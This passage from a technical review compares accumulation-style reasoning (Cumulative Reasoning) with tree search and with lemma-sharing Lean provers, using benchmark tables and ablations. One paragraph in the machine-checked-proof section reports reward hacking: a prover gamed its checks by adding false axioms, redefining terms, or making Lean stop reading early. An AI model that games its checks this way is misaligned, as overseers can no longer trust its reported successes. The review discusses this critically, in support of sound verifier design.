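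Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using GPT-3.5 on the 534 problems:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 73.03% |
| Without random choice of premises | 68.73% |
| Without the verifier or random choice | 67.23% |
| Without the verifier | 64.23% |
| One chain of thought, for comparison | 64.61% |

The verifier made the largest difference. Without it, the method did no better than a single chain of thought. But when the program didn't choose premises at random, the verifier added only 1.5 points, less than the standard error of almost three. This may be because random premises lead to more varied proposals, both good and bad, and the verifier removes many of the bad ones.

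The experiment didn't include a version in which each proposal could use only the conclusions on its own path. It therefore shows the value of checking conclusions, but doesn't isolate the effect of sharing them across paths.

The mathematics results are also hard to attribute to accumulation. On 500 competition problems, GPT-4 scored 54.2% with Cumulative Reasoning and 48.8% with chain-of-thought prompting with complex worked examples. When both methods received their earlier answers as hints, the scores were 58.0% and 53.8%. The gain was largest on the hardest problems, where the score rose from 22.4% to 32.1%, but with hints that gain shrank to 3.4 points.

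With Python available, Cumulative Reasoning scored 72.2%, compared with 52.0% for PAL, in which the model writes a program to calculate the answer, and 60.8% for ToRA, which alternates between reasoning and code. These gains are too large to be chance. But the Cumulative Reasoning prompt also sets out hints and smaller questions, which could have helped even without any reuse of conclusions between branches.

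### Logic tests that include tree search

Sun and colleagues ran both methods as baselines for DetermLR, their own version of accumulation, so they had no obvious reason to favor either one. LogiQA contains multiple-choice questions from China's civil service exam. In ProofWriter, the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules, and in Logical Deduction it is to work out the order of a set of objects. The standard errors below are for the differences between the two methods with GPT-4 and treat the two sets of answers as independent.

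| Benchmark | Questions | Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 | Cumulative Reasoning, GPT-4 | Standard error | Tree of Thoughts, GPT-3.5 | Cumulative Reasoning, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 179 | 43.02% | 45.25% | 5.2 points | 26.25% | 31.84% |
| ProofWriter | 600 | 70.33% | 71.67% | 2.6 points | 54.16% | 59.16% |
| FOLIO | 204 | 69.12% | 69.11% | 4.6 points | 59.80% | 59.80% |
| Logical Deduction | 300 | 76.83% | 78.33% | 3.4 points | 66.33% | 71.00% |

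With GPT-4, Cumulative Reasoning is ahead of tree search by 1.3 points over all 1,283 questions, with a standard error of 1.8. Its leads on individual benchmarks are also smaller than their standard errors. The lead on LogiQA comes from four questions, and the two methods tie on FOLIO.

With GPT-3.5, accumulation beats tree search by 4.2 points, slightly more than twice the standard error. Accumulation may help a weaker model more, but the evidence is weak. Both methods answered the same questions, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller than the standard error indicates.

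The difference in speed was clearer. Cumulative Reasoning took an average of 14.5 steps and 100 seconds per problem, compared with 18.4 steps and 143 seconds for Tree of Thoughts. Elapsed time is a better measure of the work involved than the number of visited states, though it also depends on how the programs make their requests.

With GPT-4, DetermLR, a more careful form of accumulation, beat Tree of Thoughts by 6 to 11 points on these benchmarks. But without its record of earlier attempts, it scored below Tree of Thoughts on all four, even though it still chose its premises by relevance. Sun and colleagues also had more reason to refine their own method than the baselines.

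### Tree search wins a later test

He and Roy (2025), in *LogicTree*, got the opposite result with newer models. They also compared two versions of LogicTree, their own method, which adds a shared store of facts to a tree search. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Benchmark | Tree of Thoughts | Cumulative Reasoning | LogicTree without the store | LogicTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicNLI | 69.3% | 54.0% | 72.0% | 78.7% |
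| ParaRules | 75.0% | 75.3% | 87.5% | 96.3% |
| PrOntoQA-OOD | 86.5% | 91.5% | 88.0% | 99.0% |
| ProofWriter | 91.0% | 75.3% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| RobustLR | 89.2% | 76.7% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| All 1,790 problems | 83.1% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 95.6% |

Tree of Thoughts beat Cumulative Reasoning by 7.6 points overall, more than five times the standard error. It had similar leads with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3 70B. But Cumulative Reasoning did better on PrOntoQA-OOD with all three models.

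Different scoring may be one reason for the change. He and Roy checked the proofs by hand and accepted one only if every step it relied on was valid. Sun and colleagues counted correct answers, which a model can also reach through bad reasoning.

The choice of premises also mattered. Cumulative Reasoning combined premises at random, so many of its steps produced no new fact. Tree of Thoughts started each step from an earlier result, which guided the model better. Cumulative Reasoning averaged 24.6 steps and Tree of Thoughts averaged 15.7. These counts aren't fully comparable because Tree of Thoughts was allowed up to 80 steps, while Cumulative Reasoning ran with its default settings, which may have been too restrictive for long proofs.

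Differences between the two teams' implementations could matter just as much. Both teams used 600 of the hardest ProofWriter problems. Cumulative Reasoning scored about 72% in the tests by Sun and colleagues and 75% in those by He and Roy, while Tree of Thoughts scored 70% and 91%. A better model should have helped both methods, so the much larger gain for Tree of Thoughts suggests that He and Roy's version of it also worked better, and that neither team's ranking should count as a general result.

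### The effect of sharing facts

LogicTree comes closest to isolating the value of reuse. It searches a tree depth-first, but every branch can use facts found on earlier branches:

1. Start from a known fact, such as "The bald eagle likes the dog".
2. Have the model select the rules that this fact could help to satisfy, such as the rule that anyone who both needs and likes the dog also likes the tiger.
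3. Try to derive a new fact from the known fact and one rule. Here the attempt fails, because the rule also requires that the eagle needs the dog.
4. Have the model look for the missing fact in the store, which contains the given facts and everything derived so far.
5. If it's there, try the derivation again and add the result to the store. Otherwise, backtrack.

In an ordinary tree search, this branch could fail even if another branch had already shown that the eagle needs the dog. Removing the store lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 4 to 11 points, depending on the benchmark, and by nearly eight points overall. It lowered Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy by 5 to 11 points.

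These losses are probably an upper estimate of what sharing conclusions contributes, because the store also holds the given facts and lets the program recognize duplicates and abandon branches that only repeat what is already stored. They are still much better evidence for reuse than the Game of 24 results.

LogicTree doesn't separately check whether new facts are correct. Its "verification" step only compares each fact with the hypothesis to see whether the proof is finished. Sharing facts still worked, probably because each derivation uses only one rule and the rules are explicit. Sharing unchecked facts would be riskier in problems where a single step is harder to get right.

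LogicTree also shows that a program can combine the two methods. The tree determines which fact to work on next, and the program can take results from other branches out of the store when it needs them to apply a rule. He and Roy credit part of LogicTree's lead over Tree of Thoughts to choosing rules and facts separately, so the store doesn't account for all of it.

### Equal token budgets

No published experiment appears to compare accumulation with tree search at equal token budgets. Zhang and colleagues counted visited states, Sun and colleagues counted steps and seconds, and He and Roy counted steps, mostly as calls to the model.

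Wang and colleagues did match budgets, but none of the seven strategies they tested stores verified conclusions. The closest was a debate in which six copies of the model read each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds. The answers became more alike with each round, and for the same budget the debate usually did worse than self-consistency. Attempts that share a store of verified conclusions might also become more alike, though a verifier should keep out some of the wrong answers that spread in a debate.

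A fair test would need to cover several token budgets, because some methods don't use all the tokens they are allowed. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (2026) compares two tree search methods. One merges similar branches and uses about 2,000 tokens whether the limit is 3,000 or 10,000, because merging permanently removes branches it could have explored. The other, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, needs a substantial number of tokens to get started before it benefits from a larger budget. The merging method could therefore look better at a low limit but worse at a high one.

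*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) reports that one tree-search method's accuracy on grade-school mathematics levels off beyond a certain budget and then falls slightly, while token use keeps growing.

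## What has reuse gained in machine-checked proof?

Reuse should work best when the verifier almost never accepts a false conclusion and every conclusion includes the assumptions it depends on. The proof language Lean nearly meets both conditions, so researchers can use it to test whether shared results help a language model without false results distorting the test.

### Lean as the verifier

Lean is a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof, as Leo Yao explains in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). A language model's finished proof counts only if the kernel accepts it.

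A problem from the 1969 Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, shows what Lean lemmas look like. The task is to prove that if 24 divides n + 1, it also divides the sum of n's divisors. For n = 23, that sum is 1 + 23 = 24. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* includes a plan for the proof with four lemmas:

- If 24 divides n + 1, then n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3.
- If 24 divides n + 1, then n leaves remainder 7 when divided by 8.
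- If n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, then 3 divides the sum of n's divisors.
- If n leaves remainder 7 when divided by 8, then 8 divides the sum of n's divisors.

Each lemma includes its own condition, so any branch can use it. Without its condition, the third lemma would be false (for n = 1 the sum is 1), so the checker would reject any proof of it.

A program can also turn a result from the middle of a proof into a separate lemma. In Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *ProofEvolve*, the program finds the variables x and the assumptions A₁ to Aₘ that the proof of a conclusion C actually used, and writes them into the statement:

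for all x: A₁ → … → Aₘ → C

Lean then checks the new lemma. This serves the same purpose as the labels in de Kleer's system, without relying on the model to report its assumptions.

Ye and colleagues rechecked more than 400 solutions and found no false positives. A reliable chain of 100 steps requires no more than about one wrong acceptance in 2,000, and 400 checks would probably find no errors even at that rate, so the result doesn't show that Lean meets the limit. Both checks also used the same kernel, which makes the result mainly evidence that the surrounding software worked, and the kernel's design is the better reason to trust Lean.

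The surrounding software does need checking. During training, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* received a reward for any proof that compiled and left the target theorem unchanged, and it learned to cheat. On 1,024 training problems, 97.6% of its proofs passed these checks, but only 27.9% passed a stricter inspection of the code. Its tricks included adding a false axiom, redefining a term that the theorem used, and telling Lean to stop reading before it reached the theorem. A false axiom in a shared store would let Lean accept a proof of anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

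Somebody also has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

### How LEAP shares lemmas

Lean rejects a sound argument if its code contains a mistake, so false rejections are common. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 128 attempts at each of 30 olympiad-style problems, and it solved 20% of them. It still solved 20% when they also gave it a correct proof in ordinary language, so the difficulty was in writing long, correct Lean code in one go.

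Their system, LEAP, uses the same general-purpose model but splits the work into lemmas. It keeps an AND-OR graph, in which a goal needs any one of its plans to succeed and a plan needs all of its subgoals. The four lemmas above would be the subgoals of one plan for the 1969 problem. LEAP works as follows:

1. Put the theorem into the graph as the first goal.
2. Collect the goal's statement, its dependencies and any related lemmas in the graph.
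3. Have the model write a proof in ordinary language, translate it into Lean, and revise it using Lean's error messages.
4. If this fails, have the model plan how to reduce the goal to smaller lemmas and write the plan as a Lean sketch. The sketch must prove the goal from the lemmas, but it can leave the lemmas themselves unproved, marked with the placeholder "sorry".
5. Have Lean check the sketch.
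6. Have a language model review whether the lemmas are relevant, easier than the goal and likely to lead to a full proof.
7. Check that the new lemmas would not create a loop in the graph, then add the sketch as a plan and the lemmas as goals.
8. Repeat from step 2 for each new goal, and backtrack if a plan fails.

Step 5 ensures that proving all the lemmas proves the goal. Step 7 prevents circular reasoning. Lean would accept a sketch that proves A from B and another that proves B from A, but together they prove neither A nor B.

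If two of LEAP's plans need the same lemma, they share one goal in the graph, and a single proof serves both. The plans can share a lemma before the system has proved it, whereas Cumulative Reasoning stores only conclusions that have passed the verifier. The model can also propose lemmas that its current plan doesn't need, in case a later plan does.

### Eight more problems out of 60

To measure what the graph contributes, Kung and colleagues built a tree version of LEAP that follows the same workflow but doesn't share lemmas between branches. They used Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Lean experts translated by hand. LEAP had two complete runs at each problem. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of problems:

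| Subject | Basic, tree | Basic, shared lemmas | Advanced, tree | Advanced, shared lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Combinatorics | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Number theory | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Geometry | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Total | 22 of 30 (73.3%) | 25 of 30 (83.3%) | 12 of 30 (40.0%) | 17 of 30 (56.7%) |

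The version with shared lemmas solved eight more problems than the tree, five of them in the Advanced set. The difference is unlikely to be luck, even with so few problems. In every row except Advanced combinatorics, either the shared version solved everything or the tree solved nothing, so the shared version solved every problem the tree did. At worst, it missed two combinatorics problems that the tree solved, and solved ten problems that the tree missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

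Shared lemmas may not have caused the whole gain. In the tree version, branches couldn't use each other's lemmas, but the model also couldn't see the rest of the graph, including the other goals and earlier proposals. Seeing what other branches are working on could help a model plan even if it never cites their lemmas. Kung and colleagues also don't report how much computation each version used.

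Most of LEAP's success doesn't depend on sharing. Hilbert, an earlier system that also splits goals into lemmas, used Gemini and a model trained specifically to write Lean, and solved 13 of the 60 test problems. LEAP's tree version solved 34 without sharing, and sharing raised that to 42.

### Correct lemmas that lead nowhere

Even a perfect verifier can't determine whether a lemma is worth proving. Kung and colleagues showed this by removing the review in step 6 and running LEAP on problem A5 from the 2025 Putnam competition, one of the hardest in their tests. LEAP had proved A5 within two runs with the review, but failed in all eight runs without it.

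In one failed run, the goal was to show that two sets of permutations have the same size. The model replaced the names of the sets with their definitions and made the result a lemma. To prove that lemma, it proposed another with the names put back, which was the original goal. Lean accepted both steps because each was valid. The copy had a different name, and the system treated it as new, so the model kept repeating the two steps until its budget ran out.

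The check for loops doesn't help here because the graph contains an ever-longer chain of "new" goals, with no arrow leading back. A program that compared statements while ignoring their names would catch an exact copy but could miss a reworded one. The experiment covers only one problem, so it doesn't show how much the review helps in general.

*Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes a system for another proof assistant and uses two extreme cases to explain what makes a lemma useful. The lemma "False" immediately implies the goal but cannot be proved, whereas the lemma "True" is trivial to prove but leaves the goal as hard as before. The system proposes many candidate lemmas and uses automated proof tools and counterexample finders to remove the poor ones. The copied goal in LEAP shows that a lemma can be true and imply the goal but still be useless, because it is exactly as hard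 to prove as the goal.

Even in Lean, accumulation needs an evaluator as well as a verifier. LEAP's reviewer may reject a good plan, but the plan's goal stays in the graph, so the model can try another plan for it.

### Keeping lemmas from failed branches

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* plans a proof as a tree but keeps the results in a shared store. Its model splits a theorem into lemmas and those into smaller lemmas, and a proof can cite any lemma the system has already proved, on any branch. If the model judges a lemma unprovable or fails to prove it after several attempts, the program deletes the unfinished work below it but keeps any completed proofs as "by-products", which later attempts can cite. Tree of Thoughts, by contrast, discards a pruned branch's results along with its plan.

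To stop the model from repeatedly restating the same problem, the program forbids further splitting at a depth of 12 or after a chain of five. The prompt also includes an instruction to give up on a lemma stuck in an algebraic loop.

With this search, the system solved 41.5% of PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean, compared with 31.7% without it. Both versions had up to 118 attempts per problem. On four other benchmarks the gain was between 1.1 and 4.2 points. The search adds repeated splitting, pruning and shared lemmas at once, so sharing could account for only a small part of the gain.

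*Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance, is closer to pure accumulation. In its most expensive setting, it starts by collecting facts about the problem without a plan for the proof:

1. Have the model propose about 5,000 conjectures. If the problem asks for an unknown function, for example, it might guess that the function is periodic or always increasing.
2. Try to prove or disprove each one, and move those it proves into a pool of lemmas.
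3. Use the proved lemmas to propose more conjectures.
4. After several days, when the pool holds several thousand facts, rank them and give the model the best few hundred to use in the main proof.

The system ranks lemmas by how relevant another language model rates them, how long their proofs are, and how often attempts to prove them succeeded. The lemmas it rarely managed to prove were often the crucial ones. It discards lemmas with short proofs, which makes sense because the model can easily prove them again when needed.

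Seed-Prover's most compute-intensive setting proved two of the five 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems that ByteDance's systems solved. But this setting runs for days, while the least intensive takes one or two hours, so the pool may not be the only reason for its success. The later *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a simpler method, in which the program saves each lemma as soon as it compiles and the model uses it in later steps. According to *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 87.9% of PutnamBench and the original solved 50.4%, though the search budgets are unknown. Better training could easily account for the increase, but the result still suggests that a prover can do very well without thousands of stored facts.

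### A coding agent without a graph

Numina-Lean-Agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with extra tools for Lean. It has no AND-OR graph, yet it proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, as did LEAP and a system by the company Axiom. An explicit graph is therefore not necessary for proofs at this level.

Reuse may still save time. Kung and colleagues total the reported running times at 822 minutes for LEAP, 2,682 for Axiom and 3,889 for Numina. Numina spent 34 hours, more than half its total, on problem A5, and it was faster than LEAP on four of the other problems. The systems used different models and settings, so the totals are weak evidence about the graph itself.

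Lean-IMO-Bench allows a closer comparison, because Kung and colleagues also ran Numina with Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| System | Model | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numina | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| LEAP, tree version | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% |
| Numina | Claude Opus 4.5, with advice from Gemini | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| LEAP | Claude Opus 4.5, with advice from Gemini | 90.0% | not reported |

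With Gemini alone, LEAP led Numina by 40 points on the Basic set. Letting LEAP's branches share lemmas accounted for 10 of those points, and for about half of the lead on the Advanced set. Switching models made a bigger difference on the Basic set, where Numina scored 33 points higher with Claude. Numina normally runs with Claude, so using Gemini may have put it at a disadvantage.

Numina can reuse results too, because a coding agent works on files and a lemma it has proved can stay in the file for later proofs to cite. The comparison is therefore between an explicit record of goals and plans and a more informal one.

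A coding agent's context also fills up with failed attempts. In the system from *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), an agent can hand a lemma to a second agent, which may need dozens of tool calls to prove it but returns only the lemma. The first agent can then build on the result without reading the failed attempts.

Leo Yao's thesis compares a single agent with tree search at proving that code meets its specification. The better of two tree searches, which branched on the full contexts of separate agents, solved a wider range of medium-difficulty tasks than the single agent and used fewer tokens. The single agent did better on the hardest tasks. Yao explains this by saying that such tasks benefit most from uninterrupted work.

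### Newer tests of reuse

Ye and colleagues measured a larger effect than LEAP's in August 2026. Their system, ProofEvolve, also builds AND-OR graphs, and it saves proved results for use on later problems. They removed one part of it at a time and tested each version on 60 olympiad-level problems, using Claude Opus 4.8 with the same budget. These are averages over five runs:

| Version | Basic | Advanced | Total |
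|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 22 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 32 |
| Without reuse of proved results | 11 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 14 |
| Without splitting goals | 9 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 11 |
| Without repairing failed steps | 7 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 9 |

Reuse accounts for 18 problems in ProofEvolve, compared with eight in LEAP. Eighteen is probably more than reuse gains in general. When Ye and colleagues ran Hilbert, an older system, with the same model and a matched budget, it solved 20 problems, more than ProofEvolve solved without reuse. ProofEvolve's other parts were designed to support reuse and may work badly without it.

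The scores also depend heavily on who runs the test. LEAP solved 22 of these 60 problems in the tests by Ye and colleagues, but 42 of 60 olympiad-level problems in its own paper. Hilbert did better in the tests by Ye and colleagues, solving 20 problems compared with 13 in the LEAP paper. A difference of eight problems within one paper is therefore more informative than a larger difference between papers.

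In *VERITAS* (2026), removing the search tree changed the number of solved theorems by at most two, although the tree reduced the cost of the search by about 10%. Continuing from partial proofs whose steps Lean had already confirmed was more useful, and after the first round of search it proved 8 more theorems with one model and 13 more with another.

*ShannonProver* (2026) tests branching on proofs about cryptography. When one agent stalls, a new agent can start from a verified point the first one reached, with a record of what failed. On the harder types of lemma, branching raised the solve rate from 67% to 90%. On the easiest type, a single agent already proved every lemma, so the extra branches only saved time.

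### Reuse between problems

LEGO-Prover, a system from 2023, learned over 20,000 lemmas while working through a set of problems. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined the system's logs and found that only one of those lemmas appeared word for word in more than one solution, and it appeared in just two. A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), suggests that the lemmas were too specific to help elsewhere.

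ProofEvolve's library did better. On artificial problems whose later theorems build on earlier ones, the system solved 19.8% when it kept its library and 7.3% when it started each problem with an empty one. Those problems were designed to reward reuse. Ye and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with 744 competition-style theorems and a library of 5,546 proofs that the model had written for other theorems. The model had one attempt at each theorem:

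| What the prompt included | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| No library proofs | 49.5% |
| Eight random proofs from the library | 49.6% |
| The eight most relevant proofs | 53.4% |

The relevant proofs seem to have served mainly as examples. In 92% of the cases where they led to a new success, the model's proof didn't copy any of them word for word. The eight random proofs, which were correct but irrelevant, had no measurable effect on this model's performance.

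A shared lemma is worth its cost only if it helps prove enough goals. Suppose proving a goal directly costs $5, and a $6 lemma would reduce this to $2 per goal. For one goal, the lemma raises the total from $5 to $8. For two goals, the total is $10 with or without the lemma, and for three the lemma saves $3.

*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes CoCo-Prover, a prover designed for checking software that makes this kind of estimate before it proposes a lemma. Verifying a large program can require hundreds of related proofs, so a lemma is more likely to be used several times than in a single olympiad problem. CoCo-Prover keeps one graph of lemmas for all the target theorems. According to the paper, earlier provers rarely shared lemmas between targets.

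The graph also lets the system keep working on goals that depend on a lemma it hasn't proved yet. If the lemma turns out to be false, the system discards only the work that depended on it. With the strongest model tested, CoCo-Prover cost up to 30.9% less than the best competing system. Some of that saving probably comes from its other cost controls, such as trying to prove simple goals automatically without calling a model.

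## Do models trained to reason at length still need either structure?

Tree of Thoughts and Cumulative Reasoning date from 2023, when a model like GPT-4 typically wrote a few hundred tokens of reasoning and then answered. Developers have since trained models to reason for thousands of tokens before answering. Such a model can try an approach, abandon it and return to an earlier result within one response, so it does some of what used to require an outside program.

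### How training puts the search into one chain

These models learn by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. GRPO, the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

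Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right attempt then has an advantage of A = 1.73, and each wrong one has A = −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones.

When the reward depends only on the final answer, a chain of reasoning with a corrected mistake earns full credit, and so does one with two mistakes that cancel out. This training rewards going back when something looks wrong, but it doesn't directly teach the model which steps are correct.

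On the puzzle 4, 9, 10 and 13, a model writing a long chain of reasoning might try 10 − 9 = 1, find no way to make 24 from 1, 4 and 13, and go back to the original numbers. This is depth-first search written out as text. Unlike in Tree of Thoughts, the failed attempt stays in the context, so the model can avoid repeating it and can reuse anything it worked out along the way. The chain resembles accumulation in that respect, but it has no verifier. Mistakes stay in the context too, and the only check is the model rereading its own work.

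When a model rechecks its own reasoning, it sometimes fails to correct or confirm it. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, point out that a single chain has no competing attempt to fall back on, so it can recover from an early misconception only by revising itself. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) includes a competition problem on which the model took a wrong path and never recovered, and a long multiplication that it got right but then failed to verify. Separate attempts help. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a majority vote over several long chains raised the model's accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%.

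Long chains of reasoning still outperform voting over short ones. GPT-4o, which isn't trained to reason at length, solved 24.7% of a set of competition problems, using an average of 711 tokens on each. DeepSeek-R1 did far better with more than ten times as many tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that majority voting with ordinary models failed to close the gap even at the same total number of tokens. However, *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) notes that models without this training can sometimes approach the performance of trained ones if they are given many more samples. So part of the benefit of training is that the model needs fewer attempts to find solutions it could already reach.

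### The Game of 24, FOLIO and MATH today

Tree search still makes a huge difference in the Game of 24 for models without long-chain training. *MDToC* (2025) gives these scores:

| Model | Chain of thought | Tree of Thoughts | Graph of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3% | 56% | 62% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 88% | 90% |

A simpler search can also do well. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% for a method that stays closer to a single chain. The method used the better of two runs and about 15,300 tokens, fewer than Tree of Thoughts needed.

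The game is too small to show whether a model that reasons at length needs an outside search. The 3,888 possible sequences share their early steps, so a full depth-first search has only 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,572 steps. At 15 tokens per step, writing them all out would take about 69,000 tokens. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, allowed their models up to 131,072 tokens for a single answer to a mathematics problem.

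Scores for the newest models on FOLIO and MATH are hard to find, probably because researchers have moved on to harder tests. In *Chain-in-Tree*, Li (2025) tested Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, on 100 problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The model solved 79% with an ordinary chain of thought and 87% with tree search. The difference is about one and a half standard errors, and ordinary prompting may understate what the model can do with a long chain of thought.

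In tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of 60 harder problems from APEX and the olympiad-level collection Omni-MATH, with one answer per problem. GPT-4 with Cumulative Reasoning had solved 54.2% of the MATH problems it was given without using Python. MATH is unlikely to still reveal differences between methods when they use a model like Opus 5.5.

### Graph structure in the model's internal activity

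Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, looked for a DAG of the reasoning in the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Their main test used ProofWriter, in which each problem comes with a known proof. One proof starts from the fact that Fiona is cold:

1. Fiona is cold, so she is green.
2. She is green, so she is young.
3. She is green and young, so she is smart.
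4. She is smart, so she is red.
5. She is green and red, so she is nice.

"Fiona is green" supports three later conclusions, and the proof needs it again in the last step.

The researchers gave the model the facts and rules followed by one statement from the proof, and recorded the model's internal activity on that statement as a list of numbers, z. They then trained probes, which are very simple formulas, to predict three things: how deep a statement lies in the proof, how many steps separate two statements, and whether one directly supports the other. For two statements u and v, the probe for direct support has the form

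P(link) = σ(w · |zᵤ − zᵥ|)

Here w is a list of learned weights and σ turns the result into a probability. This formula is too simple to work out the proof itself, so if it succeeds, the information must already be present in the model's activity.

In the controls, the probes did much worse when the model saw the statement without the facts and rules, and almost completely failed when the researchers shuffled the correct labels during training. In Qwen3-14B, the predictions were best in the middle layers. In one example, a graph rebuilt from the predictions at layer 22 contained five of the six true links and few false ones.

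This shows that the model represents where a given statement belongs in a proof. Because the researchers supplied the statements, it doesn't show that the model has already derived every intermediate conclusion. A second version avoided this limitation by reading the activity wherever the model mentioned a statement while solving the problem. The graph became clearer as the model wrote solutions that ended in the right answer, and stayed about as clear in those that ended in a wrong one.

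Zhong and colleagues also tested whether changing the model's activity would change its answers. They took 121 problems that Qwen3-4B had got wrong, nudged its activity partway through the solution so that the probes' predictions fitted the correct proof better, and had it continue from there three times per problem. Without a nudge, 47 of the 363 continuations reached the right answer. One nudge raised this to 63, and three nudges raised it to 73. On problems the model had originally solved, the number of correct continuations barely changed: it was 332 without nudging and between 331 and 336 with it.

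The structure therefore seems to affect the model's reasoning. But the size and direction of each nudge came from the correct proof, so the nudges may have given the model part of the solution. The reported comparison is also with no nudge, rather than with a random nudge of the same size. Since the method requires the proof in advance, it can't replace a program that helps the model find one.

### Steps that the answer doesn't use

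In *DAG-Math*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2025) studied the written solution instead. They had models label each step with the earlier steps it depends on, which turns a solution into a graph. They call the graph logically closed if every statement except the final answer supports at least one later statement. A solution counts as "perfect reasoning" if its graph is logically closed and its answer is right.

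One of their examples asks how many whole numbers k from −300 to 300 give the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k exactly one real solution. The answer is 300, one for each positive k. If a chain of reasoning includes the false claim that the equation always has two real solutions, then drops it and reaches 300, the answer is right but the graph isn't closed, because nothing later uses that claim.

They tested two Gemini 2.5 models on problems from AIME 2025, an American high-school competition, with and without the models' thinking mode. The last column below is the second score divided by the first:

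| Model | Right answer | Right answer and closed graph | Share of right answers with a closed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, no thinking | 52.4% | 17.0% | 32% |
| Flash, thinking | 64.0% | 35.9% | 56% |
| Flash-Lite, no thinking | 37.4% | 15.9% | 43% |
| Flash-Lite, thinking | 49.2% | 24.5% | 50% |

Thinking made the final solutions tidier and more often correct, especially for Flash. The graphs cover only these final solutions, so they leave out the dead ends in the thinking.

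Despite its name, the "perfect reasoning" measure is better at detecting unused steps than errors. It doesn't test whether each step is true, so a solution can pass with a false step as long as a later step uses it. It can also fail a sound solution that includes an extra check of the result, if no later step cites the check.

The graphs also show that solutions reuse statements. Flash's perfect solutions without thinking averaged 23.3 statements and 30.8 links. If each statement except the last supported one other, there would be 22.3 links, so each is used about 1.4 times on average. Some of this reuse is of facts given in the problem. In a larger collection of 2,894 correct solutions, the most-used step in each solution supported more later steps on harder problems.

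### How far back the links reach

In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built graphs of the long thinking itself from ordinary traces, without asking the model to label its steps. A program split each trace at words such as "so" and "but", and another language model picked the earlier steps that each new step followed from. They report that most steps attach either to the current line of reasoning or to the most recent step of another line.

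The method can't record the reuse of a distant conclusion from an abandoned attempt, so this result doesn't show that models rarely need one. To keep the prompts short, the program offers as candidates only the steps on the current line, back to the start of the trace, and the end points of other lines. Suppose a model shows in the third step of an attempt that n is odd, gives up the attempt after the eighth step, and uses that fact in a later attempt. The program offers the eighth step as a candidate but not the third, so the true link can't appear in the graph.

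The researchers chose these candidates based on what they saw in traces from several models, but they give no percentage for "most". They kept only traces with correct answers when they built their dataset. The finding makes it plausible that a model usually continues from something recent. It doesn't measure how often a model reuses something from the middle of another line, which accumulation is meant to allow. A link on "the current line" isn't necessarily short either, because that line can be long.

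The ProofWriter problems give a rough idea of how often a proof needs distant results. In the test set that Zhong and colleagues used, 1,173 of the 6,598 direct links in the reference proofs (18%) skip at least one level, so a program that offered only the previous level would miss them. This count reflects what the problems require, not what a model does.

### One long chain against several attempts

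Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison at equal computation in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They trained small models from scratch on hard Sudoku puzzles and CountDown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. For each game, one model learned from complete records of a depth-first search, including dead ends, and wrote one long chain. The other learned only from correct solutions and made several separate attempts, succeeding if any was right.

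Qin and colleagues matched the number of arithmetic operations instead of the number of tokens, because matching tokens would have favored the long chain. A model has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones, so a chain of 4,096 tokens involves about 8.4 million pairs of tokens, while four chains of 1,024 involve about 2.1 million in total.

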